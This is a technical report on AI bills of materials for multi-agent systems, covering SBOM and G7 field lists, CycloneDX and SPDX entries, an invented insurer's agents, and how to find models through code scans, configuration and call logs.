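# AI bills of materials for multi-agent systems: recording which models and providers a system depends on

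## What an AI bill of materials is

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured, machine-readable list that records the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system and how they depend on one another. It builds on the software bill of materials (SBOM), an older list of software components, and some government documents call it an "SBOM for AI". Organisations keep such lists so that when something happens to a component, they can find every place they use it.

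Models sometimes become unavailable. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued it had no choice but to disable both models for all users, while its other Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, kept working. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice of 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. For more than two weeks, anyone running AI agents on Claude had to know which agents called the two disabled models and which called a Claude model that still worked, and a record that listed only Anthropic as the provider would not have shown this.

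US defence contractors faced a broader version of the problem that year. In March CBS News reported on a Pentagon memo that gave companies 180 days to stop using all Anthropic products on defence work. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September, according to memos obtained by Breaking Defense (2026). (In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026).) The hard part was finding Claude under other companies' brand names, and the model version hardly mattered. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft advised contractors to check whether third-party platforms had Claude embedded in them.

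A faulty model raises much the same problem as a withdrawn one. If researchers find that a model leaks confidential text, its users need to know which agents run on it or on models derived from it.

### The software bill of materials

An SBOM lists the components of a piece of software, including the components inside other components. A payroll program might include a library for writing PDF files, which includes another library for compressing images. Each component's entry includes its name, its version, who made it and what it is part of. The US Department of Commerce described this structure as a tree in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), and gave faster response to new vulnerabilities as one of the main uses of an SBOM. When someone discovers a flaw in the image library, the payroll program's operator can search the SBOM and find the library two levels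 down, instead of waiting for each vendor to investigate.

The list should also let an operator show that a system does not use a given component. The current US guidance, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), calls for coverage complete enough that a recipient can treat a component's absence from the list as evidence that a flaw in it does not affect them. That standard is demanding, but an operator needed it in June 2026, because "none of our agents use Mythos 5" is hard to rely on if the list might have gaps.

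### What AI adds

AI systems are software, so all of this applies to them too. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) treats its AI entries as additions to an ordinary SBOM. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) likewise argue that an AIBOM must include a full SBOM or come with one, and that the SBOM must cover the software that runs the agents and connects them to their tools. But an ordinary SBOM still leaves out much of what makes an AI system work.

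A language model is mostly a file of weights rather than code. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learned in training and that turn its input into its output. Two models can run on identical code and differ only in their weights. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, so an SBOM could arguably omit the model and still meet the general standard.

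Training data shapes a model but usually does not ship with the weights. If someone tampered with a dataset or collected it unlawfully, that can be a reason to stop using the model, but no scan of the running system would find the dataset. Buyers often cannot learn what the data was because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, many of the largest commercial producers treat it as a trade secret. They recommend recording the gap as a "known unknown", a field that the list's author explicitly marks as unknown or withheld instead of leaving it blank.

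Many agents contain no model. They send text to a model on another company's servers and get text back, and the customer's code may hold little more than a web address and a model name. One of the standard checks in an SBOM is the hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. The customer has no model file to compute it from, and both the G7 group and CISA tell whoever writes the list to enter "unknown" in that case. The company running the model can also change it without any change to the customer's code. CISA describes a similar difficulty with cloud software in general, where changes can come so often that a new SBOM for each one might overwhelm both the sender and the recipient.

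An expert can work out what a payroll program will do by reading its source code, at least in principle. The code that runs a language model reveals very little about what the model will answer, because that depends on the weights, the instructions and whatever text reaches it. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA describe inputs that an attacker designs to force a misclassification, which can make a car misbehave or hide an object from a security camera's software. The attacker does not need to change any code. An AIBOM cannot list such behaviour, but it can record the parts that the behaviour comes from, so that an operator who finds a fault in one agent knows to check the others on the same model.

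### Agents, models and retrieval components

An invented insurance company will do as an example for the remaining terms.

An **agent** is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, often by calling tools. The insurer's intake agent reads a customer's email, works out what information is missing, looks up the policy and writes back.

In a **multi-agent system**, several agents pass work to one another or check one another's work. The intake agent hands the claim to an assessment agent, which proposes a payment, and a review agent checks the proposal for errors and fraud.

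A **fine-tuned model** is made by further training an existing model, called its **base model**, on additional data. The insurer made the assessment agent's model by downloading the weights of a freely available base model and training that model on several thousand old claims. A model's **lineage** is the record of which models it came from.

A **retrieval component** is anything that helps find text for a model to use while answering. Before the assessment agent proposes a payment, it searches the insurer's policy documents for the relevant clauses. The document collection, the search index and the **embedding model** are all retrieval components. The embedding model is a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers so that the search can match passages with similar meanings. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't write any of the text that customers see.

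The review agent came as part of a fraud-detection product, under the vendor's brand name. It calls the same model as the intake agent, but nobody at the insurer knows this. This is **shared model dependence**, in which several agents run on the same model or on models derived from it. If the provider withdrew the model, both agents would stop. A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it reviews.

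### Producer, host and supplier

Suppose the insurer runs its intake agent on a Claude model that it buys through a cloud company. Anthropic is the **producer** because it trained the model. The cloud company is the **host** because its servers run the model when the agent calls it. It is also the **supplier** because it sold the insurer access to the model under its own contract. Both companies are **providers**, meaning companies that the system relies on for a model.

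The other two agents divide the roles differently:

| Agent | Producer | Host | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Anthropic | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Review | Anthropic | Cloud company | Fraud-detection vendor |
| Assessment | Insurer, from another company's base model | Insurer's own servers | Website that offered the base model for download |

The distinction matters because each provider's failure would affect the insurer differently. If the fraud-detection vendor goes out of business, only the review agent stops. If the cloud company's servers go down, the intake and review agents both stop, but the insurer could move the intake agent to another host that offers the same model. A second host would presumably not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two models for everyone. The assessment agent would keep working in all of these cases because the insurer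 runs its own copy of the weights on its own machines.

The meaning of "supplier" can vary between documents. In 2021 the Department of Commerce defined the supplier as the entity that creates a component, which is the producer in the sense above. The term proved ambiguous in practice, particularly for companies that distribute software they did not write, and CISA renamed the field "Component Producer" in 2026. Friedman and Leiserson keep both ideas and call them "model supplier" and "model origin". None of these field lists has a separate field for the host, and neither does the G7 group's.

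The G7 group and CISA have a smaller disagreement over fine-tuned models. The G7 group allows a model to have several producers and would count both the companies that originally trained it and those that fine-tuned it. CISA wants exactly one producer per component. An inventory can satisfy both by listing the base model and the fine-tuned model separately, each with one producer, and recording that the second was derived from the first.

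### How the idea developed

In 2018, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, began bringing software makers and users together to discuss software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are lists of software components. In May 2021, a presidential order on cybersecurity gave the department 60 days to publish minimum elements for an SBOM, and it did so on 12 July. The list had seven data fields, none specific to AI.

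In a CISA blog post of August 2023, Lai and Spring argued in one sentence that AI is software, so AI models and their dependencies, including data, belong in software bills of materials. The G7 countries' agencies took up the idea in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's June 2025 concept paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2026 they followed it with a list of fifty elements for AI systems, divided into seven groups.

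The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that its list of minimum elements is not mandatory and creates no standard. Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a minimum. They add that some entries, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for two organisations to fill in the same way, and that the group drew up the list without the kind of open consultation that shaped the SBOM. These objections matter to anyone who wants to require an AIBOM in a contract, because buyer and seller would first have to agree on what counts as one. The vagueness matters less to an organisation making an inventory for its own use.

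On 29 July 2026, CISA and seventeen partner organisations, from countries including Germany, Japan and India, replaced the 2021 list of general SBOM elements. The new list covers all software, including AI, but adds no AI-specific fields and refers readers to the G7 list for those. Similarly, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide an SBOM, but the EU's AI Act requires detailed technical documentation rather than an AIBOM as such.

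### How it differs from a model card

An AIBOM describes a system. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI likens it to a map of the components and their dependencies. A model card covers only one model. It usually comes from the producer and describes what the model is for, how the producer trained it, how well it did on tests and where it tends to fail.

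In the insurer's case, the intake and review agents run on the same model, so they share one model card. Anthropic wrote the card for all its customers, so it cannot cover the insurer's agents or the cloud company that hosts the model. The AIBOM has an entry for each agent, both pointing to the same model. It can also link to the model card, and the G7 group and Friedman and Leiserson both provide a field for such links.

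An AI bill of materials can overlap with model cards. The G7 list, for example, includes a model's capabilities and known limitations, which normally belong in a model card. A link to the card is usually enough, and it avoids having a second copy to keep up to date. Model cards can't replace the bill of materials, however, because even a complete set would not show which agent uses which model.

### What the inventory should answer

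An operator with a usable AIBOM should be able to answer three questions without telephoning anyone:

- Which models do the agents use, including the models inside products from other companies?
- Who could cut off each model, whether as its producer, its host or its supplier?
- Which agents share a model, or run on models derived from the same base model?

The insurer could answer the first two questions for its intake agent from its own contract with the cloud company. It would get the last question wrong until the fraud-detection vendor disclosed what its product runs on.

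## What to record for each agent, model and provider

To answer those three questions, an inventory needs to record which model and version each agent calls, who produced, hosts and supplied that model, and which base model it came from. The published field lists are much longer, but some of them let people record the base model in a paragraph of free text, which programs cannot search reliably.

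### The fifty G7 elements

Cybersecurity agencies from all seven G7 countries wrote *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* together with the EU Commission. ANSSI, which posted it on 13 May 2026, expects revisions as AI develops. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts its elements into seven groups, or "clusters":

| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: author, date, format, tool, and how components relate |
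| System | 9 | The AI system as a whole, including how data moves through it |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, training, licence and limits |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
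| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

That makes fifty. Friedman and Leiserson put the total at 48 and do not show how they counted.

Nine of the metadata elements also appear in CISA's general SBOM list. The tenth, the dependency relationship, has a narrower meaning there. Under the G7 group's definition, one component can either include another or be largely derived from it. CISA's definition covers only the first kind of relationship, where one component needs another to work. An insurer using CISA's list alone could record that an agent uses a fine-tuned model, but would have no obvious place to record its base model.

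The G7 group's elements for a system are the name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, and intended application area. The group wrote them with systems of several models or agents in mind, but defined no set for a single agent. Whoever writes the inventory has to decide whether to record each agent as a component of one large system or as a separate small system. One large system is better for finding shared models, because a single file then holds every agent and model. Each agent can still have its own name, version and producer as a component.

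System data flow is the most useful of the nine elements for a multi-agent system. The G7 group's examples include the interfaces of outside services, the protocols that agents use to communicate, and the source and destination of each flow. An inventory can therefore show that the intake agent's text goes to a particular company's servers and that its output goes to another agent. However, a link or a written description also satisfies the element, so a diagram in a slide deck would be enough, even though no program could search it for a host.

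The data usage element records what happens to the data, including whether anyone logs it or uses it to improve a model. This matters to an insurer because its claim files contain medical details, and two hosts of the same model may offer different terms for data use. The system timestamp has to change whenever a model does, even if a hosted model changes without notice.

Of the thirteen model elements, seven identify the model: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value and hash algorithm. The name is meant for human readers, and the G7 group wants formats to accept several names for one model, which helps when different hosts sell it under different labels. Programs use the identifier, which can be a standard software identifier or one that the organisation made up. A closed model that nobody can download will often need a made-up identifier. If the producer gives no version,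 whoever compiles the list should write "unknown". A model name in the code does not always show which version is in use, since it may be an alias that the host can point to a different version over time.

The other six are the description, technical properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence and external references. Lineage is part of the model description, along with capabilities, known limitations and software dependencies, rather than a separate element. An inventory could therefore comply with the list even if its only record of lineage were the phrase "builds on" somewhere in a long paragraph. Recording lineage as a dependency relationship is much safer, with the paragraph kept for people who want more detail.

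The remaining clusters are less useful here. The dataset elements will matter for retrieval components. The infrastructure elements cover the software that runs the system and a link to a hardware bill of materials, which the insurer can provide for its own servers but hardly for anyone else's. One security element links to databases of known vulnerabilities, so an operator can trace a reported fault to the affected entry.

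The G7 group also considered an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how much it can decide without a person. Its members thought this could help judge how much damage a compromised system might do, and might become more relevant with agents. They left it out, partly because jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently.

The G7 group ranks all the clusters except metadata as equally important, which may be reasonable for cybersecurity in general. But a model's producer matters far more than its average response time to someone who wants to know which agents depend on one company. A team with limited time should therefore fill in the identifying fields for every model before describing any model at length.

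### A shorter list

Friedman and Leiserson also worry that if nobody knows which fields make a document an AIBOM, some companies will hold off on collecting anything, and others will spend money on data that does little to manage risk.

Their own starting list has nine fields for a model:

- name
- version or release identifier
- other identifiers
- integrity reference, such as a hash
- licence
- supplier
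- origin, which is roughly the producer
- lineage
- supporting documents, such as a model card

They propose another nine fields for a dataset. They set aside four others (the underlying sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history) because organisations cannot yet record them consistently. They keep lineage on the model list and call it critical for tracing newly found risks, although they expect trouble with models that are heavily retrained or merged from several others.

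Friedman and Leiserson's fields improve on the G7 list mainly by separating supplier from origin. If a cloud company stopped selling a model, a search for the company's name in the G7 model entries would find nothing, but a search of the supplier field would find the model. The search would still miss any model that the company runs on behalf of another supplier, because there is no field for the host.

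They also postpone adding a field for a model's role, such as fine-tuned model, embedding model or adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model). They are concerned that organisations don't yet agree on the categories. An organisation making an inventory for its own use can choose its own categories, and probably should, because a role field prompts people to ask about embedding models.

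### Writing it down in CycloneDX or SPDX

After choosing which fields to record, an organisation needs a format that programs can read. CISA names two formats in wide use, CycloneDX and SPDX, and advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with the others. An organisation that already has SBOMs should normally use the format its tools handle.

CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. Version 1.5 added support for AI models in June 2023, according to OWASP CycloneDX's version history. The standards body Ecma International adopted version 1.7 in its *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). Version 2.0, a larger revision, was due in autumn 2026, and Ecma was expected to approve it in December, according to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*.

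In CycloneDX 1.7, a model is a component of type `machine-learning-model`. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* uses the example of Qwen-7B, which anyone can download from Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. The entry lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier, which matches Friedman and Leiserson's split between origin and supplier. It identifies the model with a Package URL, a one-line code that contains the source, name and exact revision of the files. Two organisations with the same code in their inventories can be confident that they are referring to the same weights.

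The entry for a fine-tuned model has a `pedigree` section that lists the model's ancestors. The guide also recommends this section for models changed in other ways, such as by compressing them or attaching an adapter. Its example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the company Unsloth adapted for its own training software. The ancestor's Package URL in that example doesn't include a revision, so a reader can't tell which release of the Llama 3.2 files the model came from. Adding the revision would identify the release.

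The guide's main examples are all downloadable models. Many agents instead call a model on someone else's servers, and for those the inventory also needs a service entry, whose `provider` field names the host. A separate `dependencies` section records that the agent depends on the model and the model depends on the service.

If two hosts run the same model, the model should have a separate entry for each host. CISA asks for separate entries whenever copies of a component differ in their details. A program could then treat the entries as unrelated models, so they need a shared identifier.

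SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, can record much of the same information but structures it differently. Version 3.0, from 2024, introduced the types `AIPackage` for models and `DatasetPackage` for datasets, and both can record the originator and supplier. Each relationship is a separate entry with a start, an end and a type such as `dependsOn`, `trainedOn` or `descendantOf`, so a fine-tuned model can be linked to the base model's own entry. A CycloneDX pedigree instead contains a copy of the ancestor's details, which can stop matching the original. SPDX also has a field for autonomy, which the G7 group left out.

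This is where the main facts go in each scheme:

| Fact | G7 group | Friedman and Leiserson | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Model version | Version or release identifier | `version` |
| Producer | Model producer, several allowed | Model origin | `manufacturer` |
| Supplier | No element | Model supplier | `supplier` |
| Host | No element, though system data flow may show it | No field | `provider` of a service |
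| Base model | Dependency relationship or model description | Model lineage | `pedigree` |
| Exact files | Model hash value and algorithm | Integrity reference | `hashes` or Package URL |
| Links between agents | System data flow | No field | `dependencies` |

### What the agent proposals add

Suppose an insurer has an agent that drafts payments, and someone gives it permission to release them too. The model, provider and list of software packages stay the same, so none of the fields in the table would show the change.

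*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a separate record for this kind of authority. It links to an existing SBOM or AIBOM for the software and models, and adds what each agent is allowed to do. It lists each tool's source, permissions, side effects and risk tier. It also covers the documents an agent can search, what it remembers and for how long, which actions need a person's approval, and whether there is an emergency stop. For systems with several agents, it records who can delegate to whom, which memory they share, and whether one agent acts under another's identity. The model fields are provider, model, version and "hosting mode"; the last of these comes closer to recording the host than the G7 list does.

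Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for thirteen open-source agents and agent frameworks, including AutoGPT and CrewAI, and all thirteen fitted the schema. They also compared their proposal with older kinds of bill of materials on sixteen capabilities. It scored 14 points, and the best of the others scored 2. That comparison means little, because they had designed thirteen of the sixteen capabilities into their record and none of the older kinds has them.

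In another, more useful test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching the model provider, and a program that compared the old and new versions found every one. The test was not hard, since each change was to a field that the program could read. But it does show that if an operator gives the provider its own field, comparing two versions of the inventory will reveal any declared switch. The comparison can't detect undeclared switches, and they accept that the whole approach depends on accurate declarations.

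Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials". It requires the model's name, provider and version, a hash of the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before any task), and the prompt's source. It also lists the agent's tools, including those the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

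An incident Chu describes shows why an inventory should include tools. A compromised MCP server for the email service Postmark blind-copied an attacker on emails that agents sent. The model was not at fault, and a list of models would not have helped anyone find the affected agents.

For closed models, where the customer has no hash to record, Chu also suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to one version at one web address, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to its owner. The customer could check the certificate without seeing the weights, but would have to trust the provider, and the provider would have to be willing to issue it. Chu presents the whole scheme as a concept rather than a finished standard, and it has no field for links between agents.

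A narrower proposal, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), covers skills, which are packages that give an agent extra abilities. It records each skill's version, permissions and dependencies in a form compatible with CycloneDX 1.6. OWASP CycloneDX's plans for version 2.0 include fields for the tools an agent may call and the points where it needs human approval, with a separate record of what the agent actually did. In version 1.7, an organisation can put such facts in custom properties, but other organisations' software won't be able to interpret them.

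An inventory of models and providers needs to record the links between agents, because shared model dependence matters most where one agent is supposed to check another. It also needs to record tools. A translation service or a document scanner may itself run on a language model, in which case the agent depends on a second provider that is missing from its own model entry. Permissions and memory can be recorded later if time is short, except for agents that can spend money or write to customers.

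Friedman and Leiserson point out that some systems create an agent for one task and discard it afterwards. An inventory cannot list each of these agents, but it can list the template from which the system creates them.

### An invented claims system

The insurer's three-agent system described earlier is too small to show all these cases, so the rest of this report uses a system with eight agents. P1, P2 and P3 are companies that produce models. C is a cloud company, V is a software vendor, and H is an account on a public hub.

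| No. | Agent | Model | Made from | Producer | Host | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | A | None | P1 | P1 | P1 |
| 2 | Document reader | A-mini | Unknown | P1 | C | C |
| 3 | Coverage analyst | A-coverage | A | Insurer | P1 | P1 |
| 4 | Fraud checker | B | None | P2 | C | C |
| 5 | Payment drafter | A | None | P1 | P1 | P1 |
| 6 | Payment reviewer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | V |
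| 7 | Letter writer | L-letters | L, from P3 | Insurer | Insurer | P3 |
| 8 | Policy searcher | H's model | Unknown | H | Insurer | Public hub |

"None" means that the producer says it trained the model from scratch. P1 has not said whether it made A-mini from A, so the insurer has to enter "unknown" in that cell, even if the similar name suggests that it did. The insurer should not enter "withheld", which in CISA's terms is for facts that the author of the list knows and chooses to leave out.

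The insurer is the producer of A-coverage because it chose the training data and ordered the fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning ran on P1's machines and P1 still holds the weights. The insurer also produced L-letters, by downloading Model L, whose weights P3 publishes for anyone to use, and training it itself. H counts as the producer of the policy searcher's model only because H published it. The hub page doesn't show whether H trained the model, fine-tuned somebody else's or just uploaded a copy.

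A second table records how the agents work together and what they can do:

| No. | Agent | Gets work from | Tools and permissions | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Customers | Reads email, opens claims | No |
| 2 | Document reader | 1 | Reads invoices and photos | No |
| 3 | Coverage analyst | 2 | Reads claims, asks agent 8 | No |
| 4 | Fraud checker | 3 | Searches past claims | No |
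| 5 | Payment drafter | 4 | Creates draft payments | No |
| 6 | Payment reviewer | 5 | Releases or blocks payments | Above a set amount |
| 7 | Letter writer | 6 | Sends letters to customers | For refusals |
| 8 | Policy searcher | 3 | Searches policy documents | No |

The coverage analyst makes a good example of a full entry, since it involves a fine-tuned model, a base model, an outside host and another agent. In CycloneDX style, the relevant part of the file could look like this:

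```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "agent-3",
      "name": "Coverage analyst",
      "version": "4.2"
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "a-coverage-at-p1",
      "name": "A-coverage",
      "version": "2026-09-14",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Insurer" },
      "supplier": { "name": "P1" },
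      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "A",
            "version": "2026-05-02",
            "manufacturer": { "name": "P1" },
            "properties": [
              { "name": "insurer:model-id", "value": "p1-a-2026-05-02" }
            ]
          }
        ]
      },
      "properties": [
        { "name": "insurer:weights-hash", "value": "unknown" }
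      ]
    }
  ],
  "services": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "p1-api",
      "name": "P1 model service",
      "provider": { "name": "P1" }
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "agent-3", "dependsOn": ["a-coverage-at-p1", "agent-8"] },
    { "ref": "a-coverage-at-p1", "dependsOn": ["p1-api"] }
  ]
}
```

Entries refer to each other by their `bom-ref` values, and `agent-8` has its own entry elsewhere in the file. The two lines under `dependencies` record that the coverage analyst depends on its model and the policy searcher, and that the model depends on P1's servers. The hash is unknown because P1 has never given the insurer the model's weights.

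The insurer defined the property `insurer:model-id` itself. The intake agent and the payment drafter also use Model A, and if their model entry has the same identifier, one search finds all three agents. Without the identifier, the search would have to match names, and it would fail if somebody typed "Model A" in one place and "A" in another. The identifier includes the version, so a search for every version of A would use only the first part.

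A plain dependency cannot show that one agent checks another's work, so the payment reviewer's entry needs another custom property, such as `insurer:checks` with the value `agent-5`.

The reviewer also needs a model entry, even though the insurer knows nothing about the model yet. Without one, the product would look like software with no model. The entry should have its own label, such as `unknown-model-agent-6`. If the insurer later bought a second product with an undisclosed model and pointed both agents to a single entry called "unknown", a program would report that they share a model, which nobody has established. The insurer should also use the CycloneDX setting that marks the file as incomplete, because the payment reviewer may run on the same model as the agent that drafted the payment.

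## Finding the models in code, configuration and logs

The insurer cannot inspect V's payment reviewer, so it will have to ask V which models the product uses. The insurer wrote the other seven agents and can identify their models without outside help. The source code is the easiest place to start. Configuration files and training records supply model names that the code leaves out, and logs show which models actually handled requests.

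### Scanning the code

A code scan looks for model names, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4o`, and for client libraries, which are packages of code for calling a company's models. Cisco's *AI BOM*, for example, parses Python code, works out the full name of each function or class the code uses, and looks up that name in a catalogue of AI components. An optional step uses a language model to extract the model names. Cisco has since added support for other languages, including Java and Go, and the tool can also scan cloud environments.

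Scans work well when a developer has typed the model's name into the program. But suppose the intake agent contains these lines:

```python
model_name = os.environ["CLAIMS_MODEL"]
reply = client.responses.create(model=model_name, input=email_text)
```

The scan will find the client library and the call, but not the model, because the model's name comes from an environment variable that an administrator sets outside the code. The administrator could move the agent from Model A to Model B without changing the code, and a second scan would give the same result.

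Even a model name in the code may not identify the version. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, scanned 200 open-source Python systems that use language models. The scanner found that 72 of them (36%) called a model by an alias, such as `gpt-4o`, instead of a fixed version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. The researchers checked 23 of these findings by hand, and 22 were correct. They did not estimate how many cases the scanner missed, so the true share could be higher. When a scan finds an alias, the insurer should record the alias as written and enter the version as "unknown" until a log shows it.

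A list of names also doesn't show which agent uses which model. The insurer could learn that "A" appears somewhere in its claims software and still not know that the intake agent and the payment drafter share it. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a dependency graph, a map of agents and components with a line for each dependency.

AgentFlow relies on the fact that many developers build agents with a framework, a library in which one statement declares an agent's model, instructions and tools. It recognises 143 kinds of statement across five Python frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. It builds the graph in three steps:

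1. It finds the statements that declare agents, models, tools and so on, and traces each variable back to its definition.
2. It connects each agent to its own model, instructions, tools and memory.
3. It connects agents that can hand work to each other or that read and write the same memory.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a research agent that can hand work to an agent that sends emails. Both use `gpt-4o`, so the inventory would show a shared model. The graph includes every hand-over the code permits, even if it never happens, so it is a poor record of what the system did. It is still a good starting point for an inventory, because an operator wants to know what the system could depend on.

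Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 agent projects from GitHub. To test the inventories, they took 20 projects of various sizes for each of the five frameworks and ran AgentFlow and three other scanners on all 100. AgentFlow completed 98, and the other three scanners completed all 100.

| Scanner | Agents found | Models found | Links from an agent to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 784 | 260 | 254 |
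| Drako | 141 | 201 | None |
| Trusera | None | 236 | None |
| Cisco | 17 | 90 | 20 |

Trusera's scanner found almost as many models as AgentFlow, so a simple scanner may be enough to check whether a model appears anywhere in the code. Finding which agents share that model requires the links in the last column.

These counts include everything each tool reported, so any false detections would raise them. Wang and colleagues checked AgentFlow's inventories against the source code but give no error rate. AgentFlow found 254 links for 784 agents, so it connected at most a third of the agents to a model. Some of the others probably take the model name from a setting, as the intake agent does, or use the framework's default model.

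AgentFlow also works less well on agents built without a framework, and it reads only Python. It takes a median of about 14 seconds per project across the collection, so an organisation that uses one of the five frameworks could run it after every code change.

### Reading configuration and training records

The value of `CLAIMS_MODEL` is probably in a deployment file or on a cloud service's settings page. The insurer should read it from the live system, because the sample settings stored with the code may list a cheaper model for testing.

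Finding all the configuration can be hard. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, studied how 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They read 50 applications by hand to define the categories, then used a language model to classify the rest. On those 50, the model's labels matched the human labels 98.3% of the time, excluding cases it marked as unsure.

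In the study, 85.2% of the applications keep their list of servers in a file, but developers have not settled on a name for it. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the repositories that use a file, and `mcp_servers.json` appears in another 12.8%. A search for any file with "mcp" in its name would find about 69%.

Other applications have no such file. About 15% keep the list only in a database, which may be the storage in a user's web browser. ChatMCP uses a file on desktops and phones but browser storage on the web, so someone who checks only the desktop version could miss servers that web users have added. A few applications take the server's address from the command that starts them and leave no record of it in their files.

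The study covers connections to tools, so its percentages may not hold for model settings. It still matters for a model inventory because a tool can run on its own model. Almost 19% of the applications connect to MCP servers with their own code instead of an official library, so a code scan that looks only for the library would miss them.

If the organisation fine-tuned a model itself, the configuration may give only the new name. The letter writer's settings point to "L-letters" but don't record that the insurer made it from P3's Model L. That fact should be in the training records. Many teams keep these in MLflow, an open-source platform that stores the settings, results and model versions from training runs.

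*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns such records into an AIBOM in SPDX format. The tool copies structured facts, such as version numbers and training settings, from MLflow. It can also collect dataset details from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and model details from Hugging Face. If one source has nothing for a field, the tool tries the next. When a description isn't stored in structured form, a language model summarizes the code and documentation.

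Pepe and colleagues tried AIGen on eight open-source machine-learning projects. They rated 59% of the 124 fields it filled in as perfect and 32% as good, meaning the field had only minor omissions. Fields that came directly from MLflow or Kaggle were consistently perfect. The mistakes were mostly in the written descriptions, where the language model sometimes invented details or lost context in long files. The insurer could let a language model draft a description, but should copy the producer, version and base model from a record or have a person check them.

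The test is weak evidence of how complete an ordinary company's training records are, because Pepe and colleagues added MLflow to the eight projects themselves. If an employee fine-tuned a model without MLflow, AIGen would have no training record to copy. The projects were also conventional machine learning, and none of those the researchers describe was a system of agents.

A-coverage, the model used for coverage analysis, was trained on P1's machines, and P1 holds the record. The insurer should save its own copy of the fine-tuning request, including the exact version of Model A, before P1 deletes the original.

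### Checking against logs of actual calls

Code and configuration show which models a system is supposed to call. To find out which ones it did call, the insurer needs a log entry for each call. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, has one format for single model calls, in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and another for agents, in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. These are the most useful fields for an inventory:

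| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | The agent's name | Math Tutor |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the agent asked for | `gpt-4` |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | `gpt-4-0613` |
| `server.address` | The address of the server | `example.com` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The logging software's best guess at the provider | `openai` |

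Comparing the requested and responding models in a log shows which version an alias pointed to. If the intake agent requests "A" and the log lists "A, version 2026-05-02" as the model that answered, the insurer can replace "unknown" in its inventory with that version. OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require the responding-model field, so some logs will lack it. The logged name may also be wrong if a host has substituted another model, and detecting that takes a separate test.

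Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so OpenTelemetry warns that the logged provider may differ from the real one. For the same reason, a code scan that finds OpenAI's client library doesn't establish that OpenAI is the provider. The server address is better evidence of the host. If calls pass through an intermediary, the log should give the address of the server behind it, but the logging software may be unable to determine that address.

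Logs cover only calls that were made and recorded, so a month of logs may contain nothing from an agent that handles flood claims. Some operators also save space by keeping only a sample of their calls, which could drop a rarely used model. The insurer can avoid this by keeping at least one entry for every combination of agent, model and server address, even if it samples the rest.

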